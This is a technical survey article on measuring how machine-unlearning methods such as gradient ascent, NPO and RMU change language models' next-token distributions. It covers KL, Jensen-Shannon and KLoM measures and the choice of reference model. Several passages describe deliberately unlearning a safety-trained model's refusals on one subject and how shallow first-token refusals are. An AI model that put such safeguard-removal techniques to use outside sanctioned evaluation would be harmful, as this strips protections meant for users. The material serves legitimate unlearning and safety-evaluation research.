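# Measuring how machine unlearning changes a model's output distributions

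## Unlearning, refusals and output distributions

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained model lose something specific it learned, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, knowledge useful for making weapons, or a habit of responding in a certain way. Much of the early motivation came from privacy law. Rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask for their data to be deleted, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Retraining from scratch without the data would solve this problem, but it is usually too expensive for a large language model. Developers therefore edit the existing model, mostly with a short round of further training, and the edit tends to affect more than its target.

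An unlearning task is defined by a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The retain set covers only a sample of what the model can do, so unlearning can also change its responses to prompts outside both sets, and those changes may go unnoticed.

### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

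A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the network computes one score for every token in that vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities, one per token, add up to 1 and form the model's output distribution. A decoding rule then picks one token (the most probable, or a random draw) and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it.

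Researchers can compare two models' output distributions before either model generates any text. An unlearned model normally keeps the original model's vocabulary, so the same prompt gives two lists of probabilities over the same tokens. The comparison requires no sampling, and nobody has to judge whether a reply counts as a refusal.

Measuring the output distribution also catches changes that don't show in the generated text. Suppose the probability of "I" as the first token of "I can't help with that" falls from 0.90 to 0.60. A model that always takes the most probable token still opens with "I", but one that samples at random now opens some other way four times in ten, up from one in ten. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a test of unlearning built on invented authors, reports the opposite case, in which a model's generated answers sometimes drifted away from the correct wording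 while the probability of the correct answer held up.

For refusals, the first token of the reply matters more than most, because safety-trained models tend to open a refusal with a stock phrase and an opening such as "Sure" tends to lead into compliance. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) therefore compares models at that token.

### Four ways to unlearn

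**Gradient ascent.** Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over prompts $x$ and their answers $y$. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, making the original answers less and less probable. The loss has no upper bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed for a simple classifier that an example the model has already stopped predicting still produces a gradient of constant size, so the updates do not shrink. In their language-model runs, the model moved rapidly away from its starting point and ended up writing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

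**Gradient difference** minimises $-L(\text{forget})+L(\text{retain})$, where $L$ is the prediction loss, so the model trains normally on retained examples and in reverse on forget examples. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example, which keeps compute proportional to the amount of forgetting. They also test a variant that replaces the second term with a divergence between the original and current models on retained text, so a measure of change can also be used to limit that change during training. Neither version worked well in their tests. Model utility fell, and models sometimes produced gibberish within two passes over the forget set.

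**Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred half and treated every answer in the forget set as rejected. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

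where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the frozen copy, and it cannot fall below zero.

The role of the frozen reference shows up in the gradient, which is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

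At the first step the two models are identical, so $W=1$ and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 once an answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, and it keeps shrinking, so examples the model has already unlearned contribute less and less to the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. For a logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

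However, the NPO formula compares the model being unlearned with the reference model only on the answers in the forget set. It has no term for other prompts, so NPO alone slows collateral damage but doesn't limit how large it can get. Zhang and colleagues got their best results when they added an ordinary training loss on the retain set.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced **representation misdirection (RMU)** in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The method acts on the activation vectors that a layer computes for each token. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU fixes a random unit vector $u$, scales it by a constant $c$, and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text land near $cu$. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the hazardous subject comes up. A second loss term keeps activations on retain-set text close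 to those of the frozen original model. Neither term includes output probabilities, so these change only because the activations do, and they should change a great deal on forget-set text.

### Removing knowledge and removing refusals

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes forget data as containing "the target knowledge or behavior to be unlearned", but unlearning knowledge and unlearning behavior are quite different projects.

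Unlearning knowledge of a fact, a book or a pathogen should leave the model no better able to answer questions about it than a model never trained on it. Unlearning a refusal should instead make the model answer, with its knowledge intact. A developer might want this for a medical chatbot, which has to discuss matters that a general assistant declines. Mushtaq and colleagues collect the safety-trained model's own refusals on one subject and use them as the answers to forget in NPO. The same loss is used to remove an invented author's biography, but the effect on safety is the opposite, because unlearning refusals deliberately removes a safeguard. The procedure has to do this for one subject while leaving the safeguards on every other subject in place.

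Researchers disagree about whether both should be called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, which succeeds when the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They think everything else is suppression, editing or alignment and should be labelled as such. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, argue that a retrained model is rarely available and that similarity of parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a model from generating the target. They define unlearning as a change to the output distribution that suppresses the target and preserves the distribution elsewhere.

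Yoon and colleagues' definition is better when someone claims to have deleted data, because a model that declines to answer may still be influenced by that data. The broader definition is more useful for refusals, because a developer who removes a refusal makes no claim about deleted data and wants to know how the model now responds to both targeted prompts and others.

Success in removing knowledge has several yardsticks, and three of them recur throughout the literature:

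- TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each; a model first learns them all and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.
- WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge over 57 subjects, and here it serves to check that nothing else broke.

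An unlearned model succeeds on TOFU if a statistical test on the probabilities of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish it from a retrained model. It succeeds on WMDP if its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing and it loses little accuracy on MMLU. Both benchmarks are still in regular use. For example, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results on each.

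An average over many subjects can hide a large drop in a few of them. Li and colleagues also tested CUT, a method related to RMU that steers activations in a direction computed from prompts that cast the model as a novice or an expert. CUT lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the target. Maini and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used gradient difference to remove 5% of their invented authors from Llama-2-7B. Answers about the other invented authors deteriorated fast, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly at all.

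The usual measure of refusal is the refusal score, the percentage of test prompts that the model declines to answer. Ideally, unlearning lowers the score on the target concept and leaves it unchanged on every non-target concept. A lower score does not prove that the model has become helpful, because a model that produces only gibberish also refuses nothing. Mushtaq and colleagues therefore report MMLU accuracy alongside their refusal scores.

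### Putting a number on the change

A refusal score needs many prompts and a judge to sort the replies. The distributions themselves allow a more direct comparison, most often by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a reference distribution $p$ and an unlearned model's distribution $q$ over the same tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

For each token, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the reference to its probability under the unlearned model. It then averages these values, weighted by the reference's probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Exchanging the two distributions generally gives a different number.

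This example uses a harmful prompt and an aligned reference model, which is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model from before unlearning. Grouping all possible first tokens into "I", "Sure" and everything else keeps the sum short.

| First token | Reference $p$ | Unlearned $q$ | $\ln(p/q)$ | $p\,\ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.624 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.45 | −2.197 | −0.110 |
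| other | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.693 | −0.035 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.479 |

The divergence is about 0.48 nats. Since $e^{0.48}$ is about 1.6, a first token drawn from the reference is, on a geometric average, 1.6 times as probable under the reference as under the unlearned model. The halving of the probability of "I" contributes 0.624, and the other two rows reduce the sum. The ninefold rise of "Sure" is the change that would worry a safety team, but it adds only a small negative term because the reference gave "Sure" so little probability.

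If the unlearned model instead gave "Sure" 0.10 and the other tokens 0.45, the divergence would still be 0.48 nats, because the reference gives both rows 0.05. But if most of the "other" tokens are "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", this second model has changed the wording of its refusals and still mostly refuses, while the model in the table is as likely to open with "Sure" as with "I".

Whether a shift of 0.48 nats is welcome also depends on the prompt. A large shift is the goal on the subject whose refusals the developer set out to remove, but on any other subject it is drift, the divergence from the aligned reference model on inputs that unlearning was not meant to affect. Feng and colleagues similarly formalise the preservation of a model's behaviour as an average distance between the old and new output distributions over prompts outside the target. They give separate weight to prompts just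 outside the target, where they expect the most excess forgetting. Such an average can reveal a change that no benchmark covers, but it does not show which replies became more probable. The measures therefore need to show both what else changed and whether it matters for safety.

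## Choosing the model to compare against

The meaning of a KL divergence depends on which model the unlearned one is compared against. The usual choices are the aligned reference model and a retrained reference, which is a model trained again without the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines both for language models and treats the retrained one as the "golden reference point".

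| Reference | Input | Desired divergence | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reference model | Target of unlearning | Above zero | Nothing was unlearned |
| Aligned reference model | Any other input | Zero | Nothing was disturbed |
| Retrained reference | Target of unlearning | Zero | The model responds as if it had never seen the forget set |
| Retrained reference | Any other input | Zero | The model responds as it would have without the forget set |

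Every row except the first has a definite target value, and in the first row a larger value is not always better. Suppose the original model has learned an invented author's birthplace and gives the correct next token a probability of 0.90. A model retrained without this author still gives that token a probability of 0.10, because the author's name hints at a country. If we treat all wrong tokens as one outcome, three possible results of unlearning compare as follows.

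| Result of unlearning | Probability of correct token | Divergence from original (nats) | Divergence from retrained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Same as retraining | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Overshoot | 0.001 | 5.89 | 0.37 |

Ranking these models by their distance from the original would put the overshooting model first, even though it gives the right answer far less often than a model that never learned it.

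Gradient ascent should raise the loss on a forgotten example only to the level a retrained model would have. The developer doesn't know that level, and different examples reach it at different times. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. When they ran an unlearning method called SCRUB on an image classifier, many forgotten examples approached their targets and then moved past them as training continued.

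Stopping unlearning too early is also detectable. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) measures the KL divergence between the original model and a candidate model on slightly noisy copies of the forget-set inputs. Models from existing unlearning methods diverged much less from the original than a control model did, so a low divergence on these inputs helps identify a model that has only been through approximate unlearning.

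The two references can also give different results on inputs with no obvious connection to the forget set. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now unlearn them. If those traces made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would be worse even at problems outside the forget set. The unlearned model would then have to lose that improvement to match the retrained model, but the loss would count as drift when measured against the original model.

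### One retrained model or many

So far "distribution" has meant the probabilities that a single model gives to the next token. The formal definitions of unlearning use the word differently. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so repeated training on the same data produces a range of different models. Exact unlearning requires the models that come out of unlearning to follow the same distribution as the models that come out of retraining. A common relaxation asks that, for every set $O$ of possible models,

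$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model}\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model}\in O]+\delta$$

and that the inequality also hold with the two kinds of model exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer who receives one model can hardly tell which process produced it.

Nobody can check this condition directly for a network with millions or billions of parameters. Georgiev and colleagues therefore proposed a measure based on outputs, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). A margin is a single number that describes how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the alternatives. For an input $x$,

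$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Hist}\{m_x(\theta_i^{\text{retrained}})\}_{i=1}^{N}\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Hist}\{m_x(\theta_i^{\text{unlearned}})\}_{i=1}^{N}\Big)$$

where $m_x(\theta)$ is the margin of model $\theta$ on $x$ and Hist sorts $N$ margins into a histogram. To compute it, Georgiev and colleagues trained 100 models without the forget set. They trained another 100 on all the data and ran the unlearning procedure on each. For every input they clipped the margins to the range from −100 to 100, sorted them into 20 bins and computed the divergence between the two histograms. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so they gave such bins a probability of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. They wanted a score of zero on forgotten, retained and unseen examples alike, and reported the 95th percentile in each group so that a good average could not hide badly unlearned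 examples.

A next-token divergence compares the full lists of probabilities from two models, whereas KLoM takes one margin per input from each model and compares how the margins are distributed across the retrained and unlearned models. KLoM can therefore detect differences in how much the models vary. If the retrained models' margins spread over several bins and the unlearned models' margins all fell into one, KLoM could be high even if the two averages matched.

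Specifying a reference also fixes a flaw in U-LiRA, an earlier test in which an attacker sees a model's output on an example and guesses whether the model unlearned that example or never saw it. The model passes if the attacker is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But a model that classifies at random also passes, because it treats both kinds of example the same way. Georgiev and colleagues brought gradient ascent close to a perfect score by making the updates so large that accuracy on unseen images fell by 20%. This doesn't work with KLoM, because the retrained models it uses as a reference classify well, and the damaged model's outputs are far from theirs.

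They accept as a reference any source of useful models that does not depend on the forget set, so retraining with the original recipe is not required. They call the choice of reference distribution "somewhat arbitrary". They also report an argument that approximate unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, not for a single finished model. This matters to evaluators who can retrain only one reference model. Two retrained models already differ from each other, so a small divergence from either need not mean that unlearning failed.

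KLoM has been limited to small-scale work because it requires so many models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) again compared 100 unlearned classifiers with 100 retrained ones. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reduced the number in each histogram to 10, but its experiment still required pretraining 10 image classifiers, retraining 30 for each forget set and unlearning 120. The aligned reference model requires no such repeated training, because there is only one. The unlearned model started as an identical copy of it, so differences between training runs can't affect the comparison.

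### Why large models seldom have a retrained reference

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a large language model usually costs too much to produce even one such reference, so evaluation relies on proxy metrics and benchmarks. Outsiders cannot retrain deployed models regardless of budget, because they have no access to the training data, as *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Even a developer with both the data and the computers may not know what to leave out. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a fact or capability may come from records that nobody can identify, and something in a deployed system's memory may never have been in the training data.

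TOFU is designed to avoid these obstacles. The model learns about TOFU's invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, so a retrained reference only requires another short round without the authors to be forgotten. This shortcut isn't available for facts that a model learned during pretraining.

Unlimited computing power would also not make retraining a useful comparison for unlearning refusals. The safety-trained model itself generated the refusals in Mushtaq and colleagues' forget set. They were not in its training data, so retraining without them would produce a model that refuses just as before.

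A developer could instead retrain the model without any safety-training examples about the chosen subject. The retrained model might still refuse, because it learned from the remaining examples to decline anything that looks dangerous. Leaving out all safety training would remove refusals on every subject. If the unlearned model then had zero divergence from this retrained model on non-target concepts, it would have lost the safeguards there that the developer wants to keep.

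Ideally, the developer would match a model whose safety training permitted this one subject and was otherwise the same. Building that model would take new examples that show it answering, and someone would have to decide which questions belong to the subject. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about attempts to remove harmful behaviour. "Forget bomb-making assistance" might cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of general chemistry, and the training data don't determine which. The aligned reference model is therefore the natural choice for refusals. The goal is then zero change from that model on every non-target concept, but on the target concept the developer needs a separate measure, such as the refusal score, to tell whether the change went in the intended direction.

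### The case for naming the reference

Yoon and colleagues argue that an unlearning claim means little unless the people making it say which model they compared against. Many evaluations measure only how badly the unlearned model answers questions about the forget set. One common score, ROUGE, measures how many words a generated answer shares with the correct one. A retrained model may still get part of an answer right and score above zero, while a model that declines every question can score close to zero and behave nothing like the retrained model. Treating a lower score as better unlearning would then rank the model that declines every question above the retrained model.

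Yoon and colleagues found this problem in how several benchmarks are used. Some later studies kept TOFU's questions but dropped its comparison with a retrained model. MUSE, another benchmark, uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks but treats lower word overlap as better when it tests for memorisation. Neither WMDP nor RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, uses a retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues consider them tests of knowledge suppression rather than unlearning.

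To remedy this, they recommend that anyone who claims unlearning report the reference model and its origin, the distance between the unlearned model and that reference, and the unlearned model's general performance relative to the reference. The distance measurements should include comparisons of output probabilities and tests with reworded and adversarial prompts.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that retraining is expensive and that the original pipeline or the records of where the data came from may be unavailable. They argue that a claim's meaning doesn't change because it is hard to check, but they accept substitutes for retraining a frontier model. A developer can repeat only the fine-tuning stage, run the experiment on a smaller model, or use the best checkpoint from before the forget data entered training, as long as the developer states what the substitute does and does not approximate.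 Otherwise, the developer can make a more modest claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the material.

This answer is convincing about what people should call their results, but it is less helpful about measurement. Divergences in a small substitute model may not carry over to a large one, and confirming that they do would require the retraining run that the substitute was meant to avoid.

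Others object that a retrained model is the wrong target, because it may invent an answer when it lacks the facts, or give the answer that was supposed to be forgotten because a retained document also contains it. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that deletion is only meant to remove the influence of certain data. Someone who wants the model to stay silent in either case is setting a policy and should judge the model against it. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants a model to stop refusing doesn't need to provide a retrained model, but still has to say which frozen copy served as the baseline.

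### Building a substitute from held-out inputs

If a retrained model is unavailable, its outputs may still be predictable. Georgiev and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributes to a classifier's output on a given input, then subtracted the contributions of the forget set. Fine-tuning the classifier towards these predicted outputs brought it close to retrained classifiers. However, their main estimates came from 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data. They found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning, but most developers of language models cannot train even one such model.

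Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, use a much cheaper substitute. They start from the idea that a model which has truly forgotten some images should treat them like images it has never seen. For each batch of forget images they draw held-out images, which were never part of training, with the same mix of classes. The frozen original model classifies the held-out images, and the average of its output distributions becomes the reference:

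$$q=\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{x\in B_h}p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

where $B_h$ is the held-out batch. Training then reduces $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))$ for every forget image $x$, while an ordinary prediction loss on retained images preserves accuracy.

The frozen original model was trained on the forget images, so using it as the reference needs justification. Mirlach and colleagues tested this choice by training a second model without those images and using it as the reference instead. The method performed about equally well with either reference. The original and retrained models disagreed on individual images, 1.3 to 4 times as much on forget images as on held-out ones. Averaging over a batch of 128 held-out images removed most of the disagreement, leaving between 2.6% and 11.5% of it. Switching models changed the reference less than drawing a different held-out batch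 did.

They scored each method by its average gap from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images, and the success of an attack that tries to identify training examples. When a vision transformer had to forget a random 10% of its training images from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, their method's gap was about 3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the best competing method. On the easier CIFAR-10 dataset, a competing method did better at the same forget fraction, with a gap of 1.5 points compared with 2.0 for theirs.

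The substitute worked less well when the model had to forget an entire class. Averaging no longer cancelled the differences between the original and retrained models, and the retrained model was a better reference. This problem may also affect language models, where the target is often a whole subject rather than a random sample of documents. Mirlach and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left generative models to future work.

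Averaging the model's output distributions over held-out prompts on the target concept doesn't work as a reference for unlearning refusals. Safety training is meant to make a model refuse dangerous prompts it has never seen, so the average would be full of refusals, and training towards it would teach the model to keep refusing.

### Before or after later training

Even with the aligned reference model, the timing of the comparison matters, because developers often keep training a model after unlearning. The model's outputs then change for good reasons as well as bad ones, and a comparison with an older copy doesn't separate the two.

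Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, studied this effect in a defence against relearning, which is the return of deleted knowledge during later fine-tuning. The defence simulates such fine-tuning and trains the model to keep the deleted facts suppressed afterwards. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of a reference model. The pre-update reference is $\theta_0$, the model straight after unlearning. The update-matched reference is $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in weights that the simulated fine-tuning causes. Both have already been through unlearning, so neither is the aligned reference model.

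Suppose the simulated fine-tuning raises the probability of some token in a retained text from 0.2 to 0.5. Before the defence has done anything, the pre-update penalty is already 0.19 nats (counting all other tokens as one), and reducing it means pushing the probability back towards 0.2. The update-matched penalty is zero, because the reference has gone through the same change. Li and colleagues express the difference between the two penalties as

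$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{matched}}+\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle q_{\Delta}-q_0,\ \log p\rangle\big]$$

where $q_0$ and $q_\Delta$ are the reference's next-token distributions before and after the update, $p$ is the defended model's distribution, and the angle brackets stand for a sum over the vocabulary. The extra term depends on what the update changed and pulls the model back towards its earlier predictions. In their measurements this pull also opposed the learning of a new task.

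Update-matched unlearning repeats a short cycle. The developer trains a copy of the defended model to relearn the deleted answers and records the change in weights. The developer then applies that change to the defended model and to a frozen copy of $\theta_0$. Next, the developer trains the defended model to suppress the deleted answers while matching the frozen copy on retained text. Finally, the developer runs short trials on a new task to help choose which checkpoint to release.

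Li and colleagues tested the method on TOFU and on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people, using two language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the reference, they started from models that had unlearned by gradient difference and changed only whether the frozen copy received the update. They then fine-tuned each model to sort news articles from the AGNews dataset. The accuracies below are percentages from runs that used the checkpoint trials.

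| Benchmark and model | No defence | Pre-update reference | Update-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.03 | 78.91 | 85.16 |
| TOFU, Qwen3-4B | 83.98 | 81.64 | 86.72 |
| FaithUn, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.86 | 78.91 | 84.77 |
| FaithUn, Qwen3-4B | 83.59 | 81.25 | 86.72 |

Across runs with and without checkpoint trials, accuracy was 5.07 to 6.25 points higher with the update-matched reference than with the pre-update reference. With the pre-update reference, the models learned the new task worse than models with no defence. The two references gave about the same protection against relearning. After an attacker retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set, the scores for recovered knowledge differed by at most 2.2 points between the two references, and both were far below the scores without a defence.

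Weakening the penalty did not make the pre-update reference work as well as the update-matched one. Li and colleagues varied the penalty weight from 0.1 to 3 on TOFU with the Llama model. At the lowest weight, the pre-update version reached 81.44% on AGNews but gave almost no protection against relearning. At the highest weight, it protected well but reached only 74.36%, while the update-matched version reached 84.62% with slightly more relearning.

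The checkpoint trials also used AGNews articles, which could have made the AGNews results look better than they should, but the gap between the references was just as large without those trials. The evidence is still narrow because the controlled comparison covers one unlearning method and two small models, and the deleted material was factual knowledge, not refusals.

An update-matched reference, which receives the same later fine-tuning as the unlearned model, can hide a serious loss of safety behaviour. If that fine-tuning weakens both models' refusals equally, the divergence between them stays at zero while the safeguards disappear. Li and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem with deleted facts by applying the KL penalty only to the retain set and penalising recovered answers separately. An update-matched reference is reasonable for measuring how unlearning affected ordinary tasks.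 For prompts the model should refuse, the aligned reference model from before unlearning or later fine-tuning is a safer baseline.

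## Computing the divergence

An evaluator who wants to measure drift on a concept chooses prompts about it, runs the aligned reference model and the unlearned model on identical text, reads both lists of next-token probabilities, computes a divergence at each position and averages the results. For $N$ texts the calculation is

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\big)$$

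Here $p$ is the reference model's distribution, $q$ is the unlearned model's, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$, and $T_i$ is the number of positions counted. Setting every $T_i$ to 1 gives the first-token divergence, which Mushtaq and colleagues plot for seven concepts. Each step involves a choice, so two evaluators can get very different numbers from the same pair of models.

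### Prompts, probabilities and averages

The measurement covers only the behaviour that the prompts elicit. A safety-trained model is most certain to refuse blunt requests for dangerous instructions, but unlearning may have changed its replies to borderline or reworded requests far more. Both models also need exactly the same input, including any system prompt and the chat interface's markers around the user's message, because differences in formatting also cause divergence.

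An evaluator with the model's weights can read the probability of every token. A commercial interface often returns probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, so the evaluator has to combine the rest into one category. Combining tokens can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. The three-token example, with its divergence of 0.48 nats, already combines tokens in its "other" row. Suppose that row consists of "Sorry", which usually opens a refusal and falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and "Here", which usually opens a compliant answer and rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Counting the two tokens separately captures this shift and raises the divergence to 0.55 nats.

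An average can also obscure a large change on a single prompt. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.01 nats and one has a divergence of 5, the average is about 0.06, which is also what 100 prompts with a divergence of 0.06 each would give. The large value might come from a question that the model used to refuse and now answers. The 95th percentile, which Georgiev and colleagues report for KLoM, would not show it either, so an evaluator should look at the largest values individually.

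### Forward, reverse and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The formula above uses forward KL, in which the reference's probabilities supply the weights. Reverse KL exchanges the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

For the same three tokens it gives a larger number, and most of it comes from a different row.

| First token | Reference $p$ | Unlearned $q$ | $p\,\ln(p/q)$ | $q\,\ln(q/p)$ |
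|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.624 | −0.312 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.110 | 0.989 |
| other | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 | 0.069 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.479 | 0.746 |

Forward KL is large when the unlearned model gives very low probability to tokens that the reference used often, while reverse KL is large when it gives substantial probability to tokens that the reference almost never used. For a safeguard that should stay in place, the second change is usually more worrying.

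Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two models alike. It compares each with their average, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the example, $m$ assigns probability 0.675 to "I", 0.25 to "Sure" and 0.075 to the rest. The KL divergences of the two distributions from $m$ are 0.158 and 0.111 nats, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is their average, is 0.13 nats.

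The choice of measure matters more when a probability is close to zero. The table below adds two invented cases. In the first, the reference gives "Sure" a probability of one in a million and "I" the rest, and the unlearned model splits its probability evenly between them. In the second, the reference splits its probability evenly between "I" and "Sorry", and the unlearned model reduces "Sorry" to one in a million.

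| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| "Sure" appears | 0.69 | 6.21 | 0.22 |
| "Sorry" disappears | 6.21 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Forward KL is nine times as large for the harmless change in wording as for the new tendency to comply. Reverse KL ranks the two changes correctly here, but only because the dangerous token happened to be the new one. In the worked example, swapping the unlearned model's probabilities for "Sure" and "other" would not change forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence.

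Both KL divergences are unbounded because each contains a ratio whose denominator can approach zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the result stays finite, but a very large value at a single position can still dominate an average. In the Jensen-Shannon formula, each model's distribution makes up half of $m$, so neither ratio can exceed 2 and the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats.

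That bound has made Jensen-Shannon divergence attractive as a training loss. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use it in a method called JensUn, which trains a model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed string such as "No idea" and to reproduce the original model's distributions on the retain set. They also make an argument about gradients. If the model gives the target token a probability of $q_k$, the total size of the gradient with respect to the token scores is

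$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q_k)\qquad\text{Jensen-Shannon: } q_k(1-q_k)\ln\frac{1+q_k}{q_k}$$

At the start of training, the model hardly ever answers "No idea". With $q_k=0.001$, the first expression is about 2 and the second about 0.007. The retain term contributes nothing yet because the model is still identical to its reference, so KL training begins with a large forget gradient and no retain gradient to oppose it. In Singh and colleagues' KL runs, the model's general answer quality fell early and did not recover. With Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two gradients stayed close in size and the model kept its answer quality.

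Jensen-Shannon divergence levels off when two distributions are far apart, which helps in training but makes large changes hard to tell apart. Suppose a reference model always opens with "I", and two unlearned models do so with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million. Forward KL is 6.9 nats for the first and 13.8 for the second, while Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.689 and 0.693. Jensen-Shannon divergence suits averages over many prompts, where one extreme value could otherwise dominate, but it is a poor measure of how far a badly damaged model has moved from the reference.

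### The first token and the ones after it

Studies of refusal often compare models only at the first token of the reply. This is convenient because both models predict that token from the same prompt, so researchers don't have to generate text or decide which model's text to use. Another reason is that in many safety-trained models, the opening largely determines the rest of the reply.

The standard evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave two safety-trained chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The opening also mattered in models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when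 Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

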